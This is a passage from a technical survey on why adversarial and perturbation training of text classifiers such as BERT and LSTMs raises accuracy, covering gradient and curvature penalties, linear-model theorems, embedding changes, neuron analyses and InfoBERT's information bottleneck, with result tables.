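Now let r be Gaussian noise, with each entry drawn independently with mean zero and variance σ². Averaged over the noise, g · r vanishes, because the noise is as likely to go up the slope as down it. Only the quadratic term survives. For any matrix A, the average of rᵀAr is σ² times the trace of A, the sum of its diagonal entries, which is also the sum of its eigenvalues. The average loss is therefore

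L(s, y) + ½σ² tr(∇²L),

where ∇²L is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Replacing ∇²L with H gives the noise version of virtual adversarial training, with a penalty of ½σ² tr(H). Bishop (1995) is the usual reference for treating training noise as a form of regularisation.

Noise penalises the sum of the curvatures over all directions, while the worst-case perturbation penalises only the largest. For a two-category classifier the sum and the maximum are equal, because H has only one non-zero eigenvalue. The penalties still differ in size, because the worst-case perturbation lies entirely along the one curved direction, while noise with the same typical length as r is spread over all n entries. This makes σ² = ε²/n, so the noise penalty is 1/n of the worst-case penalty. For an average film review n is about 61,000, so such noise should have almost no effect. Yet it gave Miyato and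 colleagues about two fifths of the gain from virtual adversarial training, so the second-order penalty can't be the whole explanation.

### Exact results for linear models

For linear models no approximation is needed, and the link between perturbations and regularisation becomes an equality that holds at any radius. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved the best-known case. A support vector machine is a linear classifier that usually trains on the hinge loss, max(1 − y(w · x + b), 0), with labels y of +1 or −1. The loss is zero once an example is on the correct side of the boundary with some room to spare. The standard method adds a penalty on the norm of w. Xu and colleagues showed that this penalty is exactly the damage an attacker could do:

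max Σ hinge(xᵢ − δᵢ) = Σ hinge(xᵢ) + c‖w‖, over all shifts with Σ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c.

(The norm on w must be the dual of the one that measures the shifts. With Euclidean length they are the same.)

The proof relies on a misclassified example, whose hinge loss is already positive. Pushing this example further in the wrong direction raises the loss by ‖w‖ per unit of distance. No attack can raise the loss at a higher rate, so an attacker with a total budget of c can add at most c‖w‖. With w = (2, −1) and c = 0.2, the total loss rises by 0.447, however many examples there are.

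The result assumes a hinge loss, training data that no linear boundary can separate, and a budget that all the examples share. If each of 1,000 examples instead had its own budget of c, the total shift could be 1,000 times as large, and the penalty could grow to 1,000c‖w‖. The theorem does not directly describe perturbation terms for neural text models, because these terms give every example its own budget and neural networks often fit their training data perfectly.

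Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, allow each example its own radius ε. For a linear model with parameters β and squared error, the worst-case training loss is exactly

(1/n) Σ (|yᵢ − xᵢ · β| + ε‖β‖∗)².

They prove a similar formula for classification, in which the perturbation reduces the score of the correct label by ε‖β‖∗ before the loss is applied. The exact column in the logistic table is an instance of this formula. In both formulas the penalty is inside the loss rather than added to it, so its effect on an example depends on how well the model fits that example.

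The model that training produces then depends on the radius. When there are more parameters than examples and the examples are linearly independent, many choices of β fit the data perfectly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, in this setting, the minimiser of the worst-case loss at every radius below a certain threshold is the perfect fit with the smallest norm ‖β‖∗. Above a second threshold, the minimiser is β = 0, a model that ignores its input. A single example with y = 1 and ‖x‖ = 1 shows how abrupt the change can be. With β = αx, the quantity to minimise is |1 − α| + ε|α|, and the best α is 1 for any ε below 1 and 0 for any ε above 1.

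Between the thresholds, limiting the largest entry of the perturbation gives solutions similar to those of the lasso, which adds the sum of the absolute values of β's entries to the loss. Limiting the perturbation's Euclidean norm gives solutions similar to those of ridge regression, which adds the sum of the squared entries. The match is exact only if the outputs are positive, the inputs average zero and β is small enough. If we assume only that the input distribution is symmetric around zero, the match is approximate.

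The lower threshold may explain why SMART and FreeLB achieve similar gains although their radii differ a hundredfold. A large model fine-tuned on 2,500 sentence pairs also has many ways to fit its data, and a very small penalty might be enough to lead training to the least sensitive of them. This is only an analogy, because the theorem concerns squared error and training that runs to the minimum, whereas fine-tuning stops after a few passes through the data.

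### How lower sensitivity could raise both accuracies

Accuracy under attack is the easier of the two to explain. In the logistic example, the distance an attacker must move the input to change the prediction is the score divided by the slope, 1.5/2.236 = 0.67. Halving the slope while keeping the score the same would double that distance. In a network the slope varies with the input, so a guarantee has to use the steepest slope along the attacker's path. Several certified defences take this approach.

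Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, give a simple bound for inputs made of bits. They define the sensitivity of a function as the average number of bits whose flipping would change the output. If the inputs are uniformly random and each bit flips with probability q, then

error on noisy inputs ≤ error on clean inputs + q × sensitivity.

A model with 5% clean error and a sensitivity of 2 would have an error rate of at most 7% when 1% of the bits flip. The bound covers only random flips. An attacker who chooses the flips can cause far more errors, because flipping one sensitive bit per input is enough to change the prediction.

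Xu and colleagues explain clean accuracy differently, by treating the test set as a perturbed copy of the training set. If each test example lies close to a training example with the same label, then a model whose loss is stable under small shifts does nearly as well on the test set as it did in training. They used this argument to prove that the support vector machine's error approaches the best achievable as the data grow. The argument addresses the question the survey left open, because it derives accuracy on unaltered inputs from stability.

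The proof needs a very large amount of data. It divides the input space into cells so small that any two points in the same cell are within distance c, and it requires training and test examples to be spread across those cells in similar proportions. In 256 dimensions, the size of one word embedding in the LSTM of Miyato and colleagues, a cube with sides of length 1 splits into about 10³⁰⁸ cells when c = 1. The argument can presumably still work in practice because real texts occupy a tiny part of that space, but the theorem does not show that they do.

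Some evidence from ordinary training supports the general idea. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) reports that both LSTMs and transformers, the type of network that includes BERT, learn functions of increasing sensitivity as training proceeds, on artificial tasks and on sentiment classification. Memorising individual examples requires a sensitive function, because the output must differ between nearly identical inputs. A penalty on sensitivity would therefore hinder memorising more than learning broad patterns. That would fit the larger gains on small datasets, where memorising does the most harm.

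### Measurements of sensitivity before and after training

If this explanation is right, perturbation training should give text models smaller input gradients or lower curvature. Few published studies have measured this, and the clearest measurements come from image models.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, compared image classifiers of the same design with and without adversarial training. For one transformer, the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient averaged 3,892 after ordinary training and 37 after adversarial training. In the adversarially trained model, the average was 11 on images where an attack failed and 76 where it succeeded. The effect was much smaller in *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018), where adversarial training alone reduced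 the slope of an image classifier's outputs by a factor of three at most. The two comparisons use different quantities, which may account for part of the gap, since a confident model has a small loss gradient even if its outputs change steeply.

*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) measured how strongly each of 256 input tokens affects the output of GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma. Only five to ten tokens had a large influence, and the first and last tokens consistently had the most. A worst-case perturbation with a Euclidean limit divides its length among the tokens in proportion to their gradients, so in such models the penalty would fall mainly on those few tokens. But these models had no perturbation training. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) finds that training a model to refuse unsafe requests lowers its sensitivity on unsafe inputs and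 raises it on safe ones. That training didn't involve perturbations either, but it shows that sensitivity can change in opposite directions for different inputs, which an average would hide.

### Penalising the gradient directly

A more direct test is to replace the search with a gradient term in the loss. If the sensitivity explanation is complete, the result should match adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did this for images, using the first-order formula above almost unchanged, with the dual norm for a per-pixel limit. Their radii are fractions of the full brightness range.

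| Training of the image classifier | Clean accuracy | Under attack, ε = 1/255 | Under attack, ε = 2/255 | Under attack, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The penalty reproduces most of the effect of adversarial training at about 60% of the computing cost, without ever showing the model a perturbed image. The gap between the two grows from 0.4 points at the smallest radius to 4.5 at the largest, as one would expect from an approximation that worsens with distance. (The adversarially trained model used only the largest radius in training, so it may not be at its best on the smaller ones.)

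The penalty worked only in networks with smooth activation functions, the functions a network applies between its layers. With the common ReLU function, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1, clean accuracy collapsed and accuracy under attack barely rose. The gradient of a ReLU network can change abruptly over a short distance, so its value at one point is a poor guide to nearby points. BERT uses a smooth function, GELU, so the approach might work there too. The effect on clean accuracy may differ, since both methods lowered the image classifier's clean accuracy by more than six points, while perturbation terms usually raise that of text models.

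In *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, Jukić and Šnajder (2024) penalised the slopes of a text model's scores with respect to the embeddings. These slopes form a matrix called the Jacobian. The researchers estimated its size from random projections, using the same trace identity as in the noise calculation. They also developed a stronger method, JacHess, which penalises slopes and curvature at every layer. The table gives average scores over eight GLUE tasks, multiplied by 100, for models fine-tuned on at most 10,000 examples per task. OPT and LLaMA-2 are families of language models from Meta.

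| Model | No penalty | Slope penalty on the scores | JacHess |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million parameters | 69.4 | 69.7 | 72.4 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 82.6 | 82.4 | 83.8 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 84.4 | 84.6 | 85.2 |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | 86.8 | 85.2 | 87.6 |

The plain slope penalty made almost no difference to the three OPT models and lowered LLaMA-2's score by 1.6 points. This result is a problem for the simplest version of the sensitivity explanation, because the plain penalty is the closest of these methods to the small-radius limit of a perturbation term. JacHess improved every model, so smoothness can improve clean accuracy if the penalty is also applied to the inner layers. A perturbation search also involves every layer between the embeddings and the output, but it penalises only their combined effect.

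In the same experiments, the slope penalty lowered accuracy on clean text but raised it on corrupted text. When Jukić and Šnajder corrupted 20% of the tokens, LLaMA-2 scored 78.6 without a penalty, 80.4 with the slope penalty and 82.9 with JacHess. However, random corruption is much milder than a word-substitution attack, which they did not test.

Haris and colleagues penalise instability under noise applied to all the inputs at once. With this penalty, models needed about 35% less training to generalise on artificial tasks such as modular addition, and about 75% less on next-token prediction. Generalising sooner does not necessarily mean higher final accuracy.

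### When lower sensitivity erases distinctions

A classifier also has to respond when a small change of wording alters the correct answer. Suppose two texts with different correct labels lie a distance D apart in embedding space, and the classifier labels both correctly with a score gap of 4.6, or 99% confidence. The gap must reverse between them, a change of 9.2, so its slope must reach at least 9.2/D somewhere on the way. If D is smaller than 2ε, the two texts' perturbation balls overlap and no classifier can label every point in both balls correctly, so the perturbation term conflicts with the task.

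Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, show how this can happen with words. In one of their examples, two questions ask for the difference between analog and digital systems, and BERT correctly marks them as duplicates. When "difference" becomes "sameness" in one question, BERT still calls them duplicates, with 97.6% confidence. To test whether robust training makes such errors more common, they trained models on MNLI's passage pairs. One method, SAFER, replaces words with random synonyms throughout training. Another, A2T, trains on the output of a synonym attack. The last two columns show how often an attack on the finished model succeeded, so lower is better.

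| Model and training | Clean accuracy | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT, A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| BERT, SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa, A2T | 87.0% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |

SAFER made both models much harder to fool with synonyms but easier to fool with antonyms. A2T gave about half to two thirds of SAFER's protection against synonyms and barely changed the antonym results, so the trade-off seems to appear only when the training is strong. The damage to BERT barely shows in clean accuracy, because few test pairs depend on a single antonym. Both methods train on replaced words. Training on perturbed embeddings might do worse, because a ball around a word's embedding extends equally towards its synonyms and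 antonyms, but that experiment is missing.

Too strong a penalty can also hurt performance. JacHess estimates curvature for a random sample of each layer's outputs. When Jukić and Šnajder varied the sample size, BERT's average score rose from 76.4 with no curvature penalty to 78.3 with 10 sampled outputs, then fell to 75.4 with 50. They attribute the drop to excessive smoothing. Chai and colleagues likewise conclude that, for text regularisers in general, a strong penalty may reduce clean accuracy and a weak one brings little benefit.

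Whether a low-sensitivity model is right depends on the task. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), which proves that transformers favour insensitive functions on long inputs, cautions that this bias need not help with real data. Peters and colleagues showed that it can do harm by training transformers on bit strings with random errors and testing them on clean strings. On many randomly chosen functions, the models came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data but failed to learn the true function, because the best predictor for noisy inputs is often less sensitive than the function that generated the labels. In one task they built to trap a transformer in a wrong solution, however, an extra penalty on high sensitivity helped it escape.

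Some recent methods try to remove only certain kinds of sensitivity. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) describes a version for BERT that penalises the loss gradient only at misleading tokens, which someone must identify first, and leaves the model free to react to the rest. *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (2025) trains the model so that the gradient points towards other examples of the same class, rather than shrinking the gradient. In a preliminary test on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the full version of this penalty gave the most robust of the models tested.

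## Changes in word vectors, neurons and retained information

A penalty on sensitivity constrains only how the output responds to the input. Training can meet that constraint by rearranging the word embeddings, changing what individual neurons respond to, or discarding details of the wording that the task does not need. Researchers have used each of these changes to explain why such defences work. Their evidence comes mostly from comparing trained models, so it is hard to tell whether a change caused the improvement or was a side effect.

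### Separating "good" from "bad"

Miyato and colleagues trained their LSTM to predict the next word before they trained it to classify reviews. Next-word prediction gives similar embeddings to words that occur in similar contexts, such as "good" and "bad", which can describe the same nouns. The table shows how close the embeddings of these two words were after training on film reviews. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for perpendicular ones.

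| Training | Rank of "bad" among neighbours of "good" | Cosine distance | Rank of "good" among neighbours of "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 3rd | 0.361 | 4th |
| Random noise | 6th | 0.377 | 4th |
| Adversarial training | 19th | 0.463 | 36th |
| Virtual adversarial training | 21st | 0.464 | 36th |

The neighbourhood of "great" changed similarly. Its 15 nearest neighbours moved closer, from distances of 0.244–0.399 to 0.159–0.331, while the weaker word "good" fell from 3rd to 15th nearest. Random noise had little effect on these distances, so the rearrangement depends on choosing perturbations that do damage.

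Miyato and colleagues explain the separation by arguing that, after adversarial training, a small change can no longer invert the meaning of a sentence, but the effect seems more modest when measured by distance. The angle between "good" and "bad" grew only from about 50° to 58°, and the ranks fell so far because many other words lie at similar distances. If both vectors have the typical norm of 16, the gap between them grew from 13.6 to 15.4. A perturbation of length 5, the radius that worked well on these reviews, could not have turned one word into the other even before adversarial training. The wider gap lets the classifier's score change more gradually between the two words, but it lowers the necessary slope by only about 12%.

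The neighbour lists cannot show whether the new embeddings cause the higher accuracy. Gradient descent adjusts the embeddings and the later layers together, and anything that made a classifier rely more on sentiment would probably also rearrange its embeddings. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, add that the method does not directly control how words are arranged relative to one another. When a review contains "good", the perturbed loss adjusts the embedding of "good" but not those of its possible replacements. Their own method perturbs a word by mixing the embeddings of its synonyms, so the loss adjusts every synonym's embedding as well.

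Moving robustly trained embeddings into another model gives better evidence that they cause robustness. When Dong and colleagues initialised an otherwise ordinary LSTM with their robustly trained embeddings, its accuracy under attack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% for an undefended model. Embeddings alone can therefore provide most of a defence's protection. But these embeddings came from training on mixtures of synonyms, which protected far better than training on a ball around the embeddings. Against an attack that uses a genetic algorithm to combine synonym swaps, an LSTM's accuracy was 1.0% without a defence, 20.1% with Miyato and colleagues' ball-based method and 79.0% with synonym mixtures.

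The nearest equivalent for clean accuracy is Li and Qiu's transfer of TAVAT's stored perturbations into BERT's embeddings, though the gain there may not have come from separating opposites. Barham and Feizi kept only the largest perturbations, pointed each one towards a single neighbouring word, and lost little or no accuracy, which fits the idea that a word's position relative to its neighbours matters. If a classifier with frozen embeddings gained as much from a perturbation term as one with trainable embeddings, that would be strong evidence against this account.

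### A comparison of embedding perturbations, word replacement and added data

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, looked for changes deeper in the network. They first compared ordinary BERT with seven other versions on two sets of film reviews, the long IMDB reviews and the short MR snippets. Two versions were trained on extra texts prepared in advance, one using SSMBA, which hides some words and lets a language model fill the gaps, and the other using back-translation, which translates a text into another language and back. Three versions replaced words during training, using the attacks A2T, A2T-MLM and BERT-Attack. The last two perturbed embeddings, with three search steps and a maximum perturbation length of 0.003. PGD-AT compares the output on the perturbed input with the correct label, while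 LDS compares it with the output on the clean input.

The researchers attacked each model with TextFooler and three other word-substitution attacks, and also tested it on Yelp reviews, which were not in its training data. The attack columns give the average success rate of the four attacks, where lower is better.

| Training | IMDB: attacks succeed | MR: attacks succeed | IMDB: clean accuracy | MR: clean accuracy | Yelp, trained on IMDB | Yelp, trained on MR |
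|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.8% | 62.0% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 91.2% | 87.1% |
| SSMBA | 61.0% | 60.3% | 93.5% | 85.2% | 91.2% | 87.7% |
| Back-translation | 41.6% | 56.5% | 93.4% | 85.0% | 91.5% | 87.8% |
| A2T | 59.5% | 56.1% | 92.6% | 83.6% | 90.0% | 83.6% |
| A2T-MLM | 49.2% | 57.2% | 92.7% | 83.9% | 89.2% | 81.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 52.6% | 56.1% | 92.6% | 84.6% | 90.0% | 80.4% |
| LDS | 71.4% | 61.5% | 93.2% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 81.8% |
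| PGD-AT | 66.2% | 60.5% | 93.8% | 86.6% | 92.1% | 88.2% |

Altinisik and colleagues conclude that perturbing embeddings improves generalisation most, while replacing words or adding data protects better against attack. PGD-AT supports the first claim, since it has the highest accuracy in all four columns. But the gains are small. The 1.3-point gain on MR amounts to 14 of 1,066 snippets. LDS is a less convincing example, because it lowered accuracy slightly on IMDB and by more than five points on Yelp after training on MR.

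Their poor results under attack seem to contradict Li and colleagues' finding that every perturbation term they tested raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler. Here PGD-AT raised TextFooler's success rate on IMDB from 80.6% for ordinary BERT to 94.7%, although it lowered A2T's from 59.5% to 43.0%. The radius may explain much of the disagreement, since 0.003 is at least 50 times smaller than the radii used for FreeLB. Li and colleagues also limited how many words the attacker could change. The results are therefore better evidence about very small perturbations than about embedding-space adversarial training in general.

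The researchers had predicted from a regression with a single parameter θ that PGD-AT would be the more robust of the two embedding methods. With a fixed shift δ of the input, the LDS loss has its minimum at

θ = Σ xᵢyᵢ / Σ (xᵢ² + δ²),

which is the ordinary least-squares estimate shrunk towards zero, as in ridge regression. With PGD-AT, δ appears in the numerator too. In 25 simulated runs the PGD-AT estimates varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of robustness, and PGD-AT did resist the real attacks slightly better on average. Cost also favours the embedding methods. Fine-tuning on IMDB took 79 minutes without a defence, about 160 with either embedding method and roughly 1,500 to 1,600 with word replacement.

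### Specialised neurons

To explain the gain in clean accuracy, Altinisik and colleagues examined individual neurons. A neuron here is one of the numbers that a layer computes for each word, and the standard BERT has 768 of them per layer. Sentiment does not belong to single words, so the researchers switched to another task and asked whether neurons respond to particular parts of speech. They used a ranking method from *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018):

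1. Fine-tune BERT to tag each word with its part of speech, with and without perturbed embeddings.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the tags from the neurons, and rank the neurons by the size of their weights.
3. Take the top five neurons for a tag and list the test words that activate them most.
4. Count how many of those words really have that tag.

For adjectives, 2 of 15 words matched in ordinary BERT and 6 of 10 after PGD-AT. Across the eight tags in the published table, 33 of 71 words matched for ordinary BERT, 40 of 76 for LDS and 48 of 73 for PGD-AT. Altinisik and colleagues conclude that perturbation makes neurons more specialised, and that the models learned the task instead of memorising the training data.

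These counts are too small and uneven to support that conclusion. For past-tense verbs, the matches fell from 5 of 5 in ordinary BERT to 0 of 5 in both perturbed models. The words that activated the PGD-AT neurons for this tag were "expire", "face", "become", "exist" and "disagree", all verbs but none in the past tense. Those neurons count as failures in the score, but they look quite specialised. They may have received large negative weights because they signal that a verb is *not* in the past tense.

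In a second test, a linear model used only the ten highest-ranked neurons. It scored 34.2% for ordinary BERT, 38.6% for LDS and 35.3% for PGD-AT. PGD-AT gained only about one point over ordinary BERT, although it had the most specialised neurons by the word count and the best accuracy on reviews.

The larger problem is that the neurons come from part-of-speech taggers, whereas the accuracy gains to be explained are in sentiment classification. Even within one model, a neuron can contain information that the model never uses. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) demonstrated this on a multilingual BERT in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. In most of their settings, they could set about 400 of the 768 neurons in the second layer to zero without changing the model's output. They also found cases in which one classifier did better with a deliberately bad ranking of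 neurons than another did with its own best ranking, so a high score may reflect the classifier more than the neurons.

Antverg and Belinkov recommend changing neurons' values and observing the output. In a test of Spanish grammatical gender, they shifted 50 chosen neurons towards the values typical of the other gender, and the model then predicted the same word in the wrong gender in 37% of cases. One could test perturbation training in the same way by disabling the specialised neurons in a sentiment classifier. If the gain in clean accuracy remained, specialisation could not be its cause. At present, the neuron analysis supports only the narrower claim that perturbation changes which words activate a tagger's top-ranked neurons.

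### Mutual information and InfoBERT

A third explanation is that a robust model keeps less information about its input. A reviewer's choice between "perfect" and "spotless" has almost no bearing on whether the review is positive, but TextFooler attacks models by swapping such words. If the model discarded the difference between the two words early on, swapping them could not change its prediction.

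Mutual information makes this idea precise. It measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Y; T) = H(Y) − H(Y | T)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label Y, or the uncertainty about it before seeing the representation T, and H(Y | T) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing T. If half of all reviews are positive, the label has an entropy of one bit. A feature that always reveals the label shares one bit of mutual information with it, and a feature that is right 90% of the time shares 0.53 bits.

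The information bottleneck, a principle from the 1990s, is to find a representation T that maximises I(Y; T) − β I(X; T), where X is the input. T should contain as much as possible about the label and as little as possible about everything else. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, applied this to the word embeddings of BERT and RoBERTa and added a further term. For a text of n words, InfoBERT tries to maximise

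I(Y; T) − nβ Σ I(Xᵢ; Tᵢ) + α Σ I(Tₖ; Z).

In practice, minimising the ordinary loss increases I(Y; T). The bottleneck term, weighted by β, penalises the information that each embedding Tᵢ holds about its word Xᵢ. The anchored-feature term, weighted by α, ties the vector Z, which represents the whole text in the last layer, to selected words. To select them, InfoBERT ranks words by the size of the loss gradient at their embeddings. For sentence-pair tasks it excludes the top tenth, which an attacker would target first, and the bottom half, which is mostly punctuation and words such as "the". Z should then depend mostly on words that are useful but not fragile.

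Mutual information is hard to estimate for text because it depends on the probabilities of all possible inputs, and most sentences never occur twice. McAllester (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no method can guarantee, with high confidence and without assumptions about the data, a lower bound much above the logarithm of the number of samples. With a million samples, a method can certify about 20 bits. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) points out that the number of samples has to grow exponentially with the information, so certifying 100 bits would take about 10³⁰ samples. This limit is a problem for measuring the content of a sentence, but not for the label of a review, which carries at most one bit.

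A more basic problem is that the bottleneck term, I(Xᵢ; Tᵢ), is the same however the word vectors are arranged, as long as no two words share a vector. An embedding layer always gives a word the same vector, and that vector then identifies the word completely. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) makes the same point about later layers, where I(X; T) cannot change during training if the network is deterministic and its activation functions are strictly increasing. Earlier studies that reported "compression" in such networks were in fact measuring how tightly the representations cluster.

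InfoBERT avoids the difficulty by treating each embedding as the mean of a Gaussian with fixed variance. The estimate of mutual information then reduces to squared distances between embeddings, so the bottleneck term pulls the embeddings of different words closer together, which amounts to clustering them. This works against the separation of "good" and "bad" that Miyato and colleagues observed, and only the other terms of the objective can keep such words apart.

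### InfoBERT's bound on the damage from an attack

Wang and colleagues support the bottleneck term with a theorem. Let T′ be the embeddings of the attacked text X′ and M the number of different values that T can take. The theorem limits the difference between what T and T′ reveal about the label:

|I(Y; T) − I(Y; T′)| ≤ B₀ + B₁ Σ M^(1/2) I(Xᵢ; Tᵢ)^(1/2) + B₂ Σ M^(3/4) I(Xᵢ; Tᵢ)^(1/4) + two similar sums for X′ and T′.

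The proof assumes a finite vocabulary, a deterministic embedding layer, and an attacker who moves each word's embedding by at most ε without changing the label a human would give. It splits the left side into the change in H(T) and the change in H(T | Y). The change in H(T) is at most log C, where C is the largest number of successful attacked versions of any one text, and this gives B₀. For the change in H(T | Y), the proof bounds how much the probability of a representation varies between texts and converts that bound into mutual information. On this argument, an attack can do little damage if I(Xᵢ; Tᵢ) and its counterpart for the attacked text are small.

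One step of the proof needs repair. It multiplies an inequality by log(1/B), where B is 4√(2 log 2) divided by the probability of the rarest text. B is always above 4.7, so the logarithm is negative and multiplying by it reverses the inequality. Dropping the negative term leaves a valid bound that contains only B₀ and the fourth roots.

Even the repaired bound gives no useful guarantee. With two categories, a label holds at most log 2 of information, so the gap on the left side cannot exceed log 2. Yet B₀ alone reaches log 2 as soon as some text has two successful attacked versions. If ten words in a review have 50 replacements each and all the resulting versions succeed, B₀ is 57 bits, while the gap is at most one bit. The other constants grow in inverse proportion to the probability of the rarest text, which is extremely small for sentences. Reducing I(Xᵢ; Tᵢ) lowers the bound, but never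 enough to exclude any possible value of the gap.

The left side is also a poor measure of lost accuracy. I(Y; T′) measures what an ideal reader could learn about the label from the attacked embeddings. By assumption, a human would still give the attacked text its original label, and the embeddings still identify every word. Almost all the information about the label can therefore survive an attack that reduces BERT's accuracy to zero. Accuracy falls because BERT fails to use this information correctly, and the theorem does not limit that failure.

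### Accuracy with an information bottleneck

InfoBERT's results are more encouraging than its theorem, but they need careful interpretation. The table covers the larger version of BERT, trained on ordinary sentence pairs to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. ANLI contains difficult pairs that people wrote to defeat such models, while SNLI contains ordinary pairs.

| Training of BERT-large | SNLI, clean | ANLI | SNLI, TextFooler examples made against BERT | SNLI, TextFooler examples made against RoBERTa |
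|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3% | 26.5% | 0.0% | 44.9% |
| InfoBERT | 91.7% | 28.7% | 36.7% | 45.4% |
| FreeLB | 92.4% | 27.4% | 46.6% | 50.5% |
| InfoBERT with FreeLB | 92.2% | 28.2% | 50.8% | 52.6% |

The rise from 0.0% to 36.7% may overstate the defence's effect, because Wang and colleagues did not attack the defended models. They generated the examples once, against undefended models, and reused them. An undefended RoBERTa scored 56.6% on the examples made against BERT because it is a different model. A second BERT with ordinary fine-tuning might also have scored well above zero. On the examples made against RoBERTa, which were not made to fool BERT, InfoBERT alone raised BERT's score by half a point and FreeLB raised it by 5.6 points.

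The ANLI scores are all below the 33% that random guessing would give on three categories. On ANLI, the bottleneck alone raised BERT's accuracy by 1.2 points, and the anchored features alone raised it by 1.5. InfoBERT did better on question answering with misleading sentences added to the passage, where it raised RoBERTa's score from 72.9 to 78.5, while FreeLB raised it to 76.3. But adding a sentence is not a small shift of each embedding, so the theorem does not cover this result.

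Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, ran new attacks on every model. They also moved the bottleneck to the output of BERT's last layer, which they compressed into 100 or 200 numbers, because they argue that a single word's embedding can't show what the word means in context. Their bottleneck layer produces a probability distribution instead of a fixed vector, so I(X; T) can change during training. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler when the attacker could replace at most 15% of the words.

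| Training of BERT | SST-2 | News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.3% | 9.1% | 0.8% |
| FreeLB | 29.5% | 13.6% | 38.3% |
| InfoBERT | 31.5% | 65.0% | 32.2% |
| Bottleneck after the last layer | 37.6% | 68.6% | 52.2% |
| The same with FreeLB | 40.4% | 70.8% | 64.3% |

This is the best support for the idea that discarding information protects a text model. The new bottleneck left clean accuracy within 0.3 points of ordinary BERT on all three datasets, so this idea does not explain clean accuracy. The evidence also does not show that perturbation terms work by discarding information. Adding FreeLB to the bottleneck raised accuracy on IMDB by another 12 points, so FreeLB must contribute something the bottleneck does not. The figures also depend heavily on the set-up. On the same news dataset, Li and colleagues found FreeLB and InfoBERT almost level, while Zhang and colleagues found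 a gap of more than 50 points.

Work on images suggests caution about bottlenecks in general, because a penalty on the amount of information does not necessarily remove the information that an attacker can exploit. In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) re-tested image classifiers that had seemed robust and drove the accuracy of some of them to zero by restarting the attack from more random points. They also built a toy task with two features, one whose sign always gives the correct label and is hard to flip, and another that is right 90% of the time and easy to flip. An ideal bottleneck would keep only the reliable feature, but the trained model used both, and a trivial attack on the less reliable one fooled it.

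### Evidence that perturbation preserves information

Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?*, found signs that models trained with perturbations retain more about their input. If perturbation terms worked by making a model discard information, these models should retain less. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on four classification tasks, with and without a 20-step search for harmful perturbations, then replaced one layer's output with a simplified version that kept only its one or two strongest patterns. The perturbation-trained models lost more accuracy than the others, which suggests that their representations were richer and harder to compress.

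These models also retained more grammar. In one test, BERT must choose a pronoun, such as "himself" or "themselves", that agrees with its subject. It scored 95.3% before fine-tuning, 65.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on news and 90.7% after fine-tuning with perturbations. Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang attribute the difference to a few dominant words. In an ordinary sentiment classifier, a word such as "stunning" can influence the representation of every other word in the sentence, and perturbation training reduces that influence. This could help explain accuracy under attack, since replacing a single word can easily fool a model that relies on it.

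Two details limit what these results show. The researchers chose the perturbation radius by its effect on a grammar test, which favours models that preserve grammar. The perturbation-trained models also had slightly lower clean accuracy on all four tasks, for example 93.7% against 94.3% on news, so richer representations did not raise accuracy here. In addition, a model could retain information about grammar while losing the difference between "perfect" and "spotless". A sharper test of the information account would use the last layer to identify which of two synonyms a text contained. This should be harder after perturbation training, and if it were not, that would be strong evidence against the account.

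In the same experiments, the models trained with the 20-step search stayed closer to the original BERT in their predictions of masked words throughout fine-tuning, which may be another benefit. Their loss had no term rewarding this similarity.

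## Steadier fine-tuning and flatter minima

The gain in clean accuracy may also come from this tendency to stay close to the original model. Fine-tuning can overfit a small dataset and degrade what the model learned in pre-training. A perturbation term may help by limiting how far fine-tuning changes the model, whether or not the model becomes harder to attack. If so, perturbations in random directions should help about as much as worst-case ones, which researchers can test.

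### What goes wrong in fine-tuning

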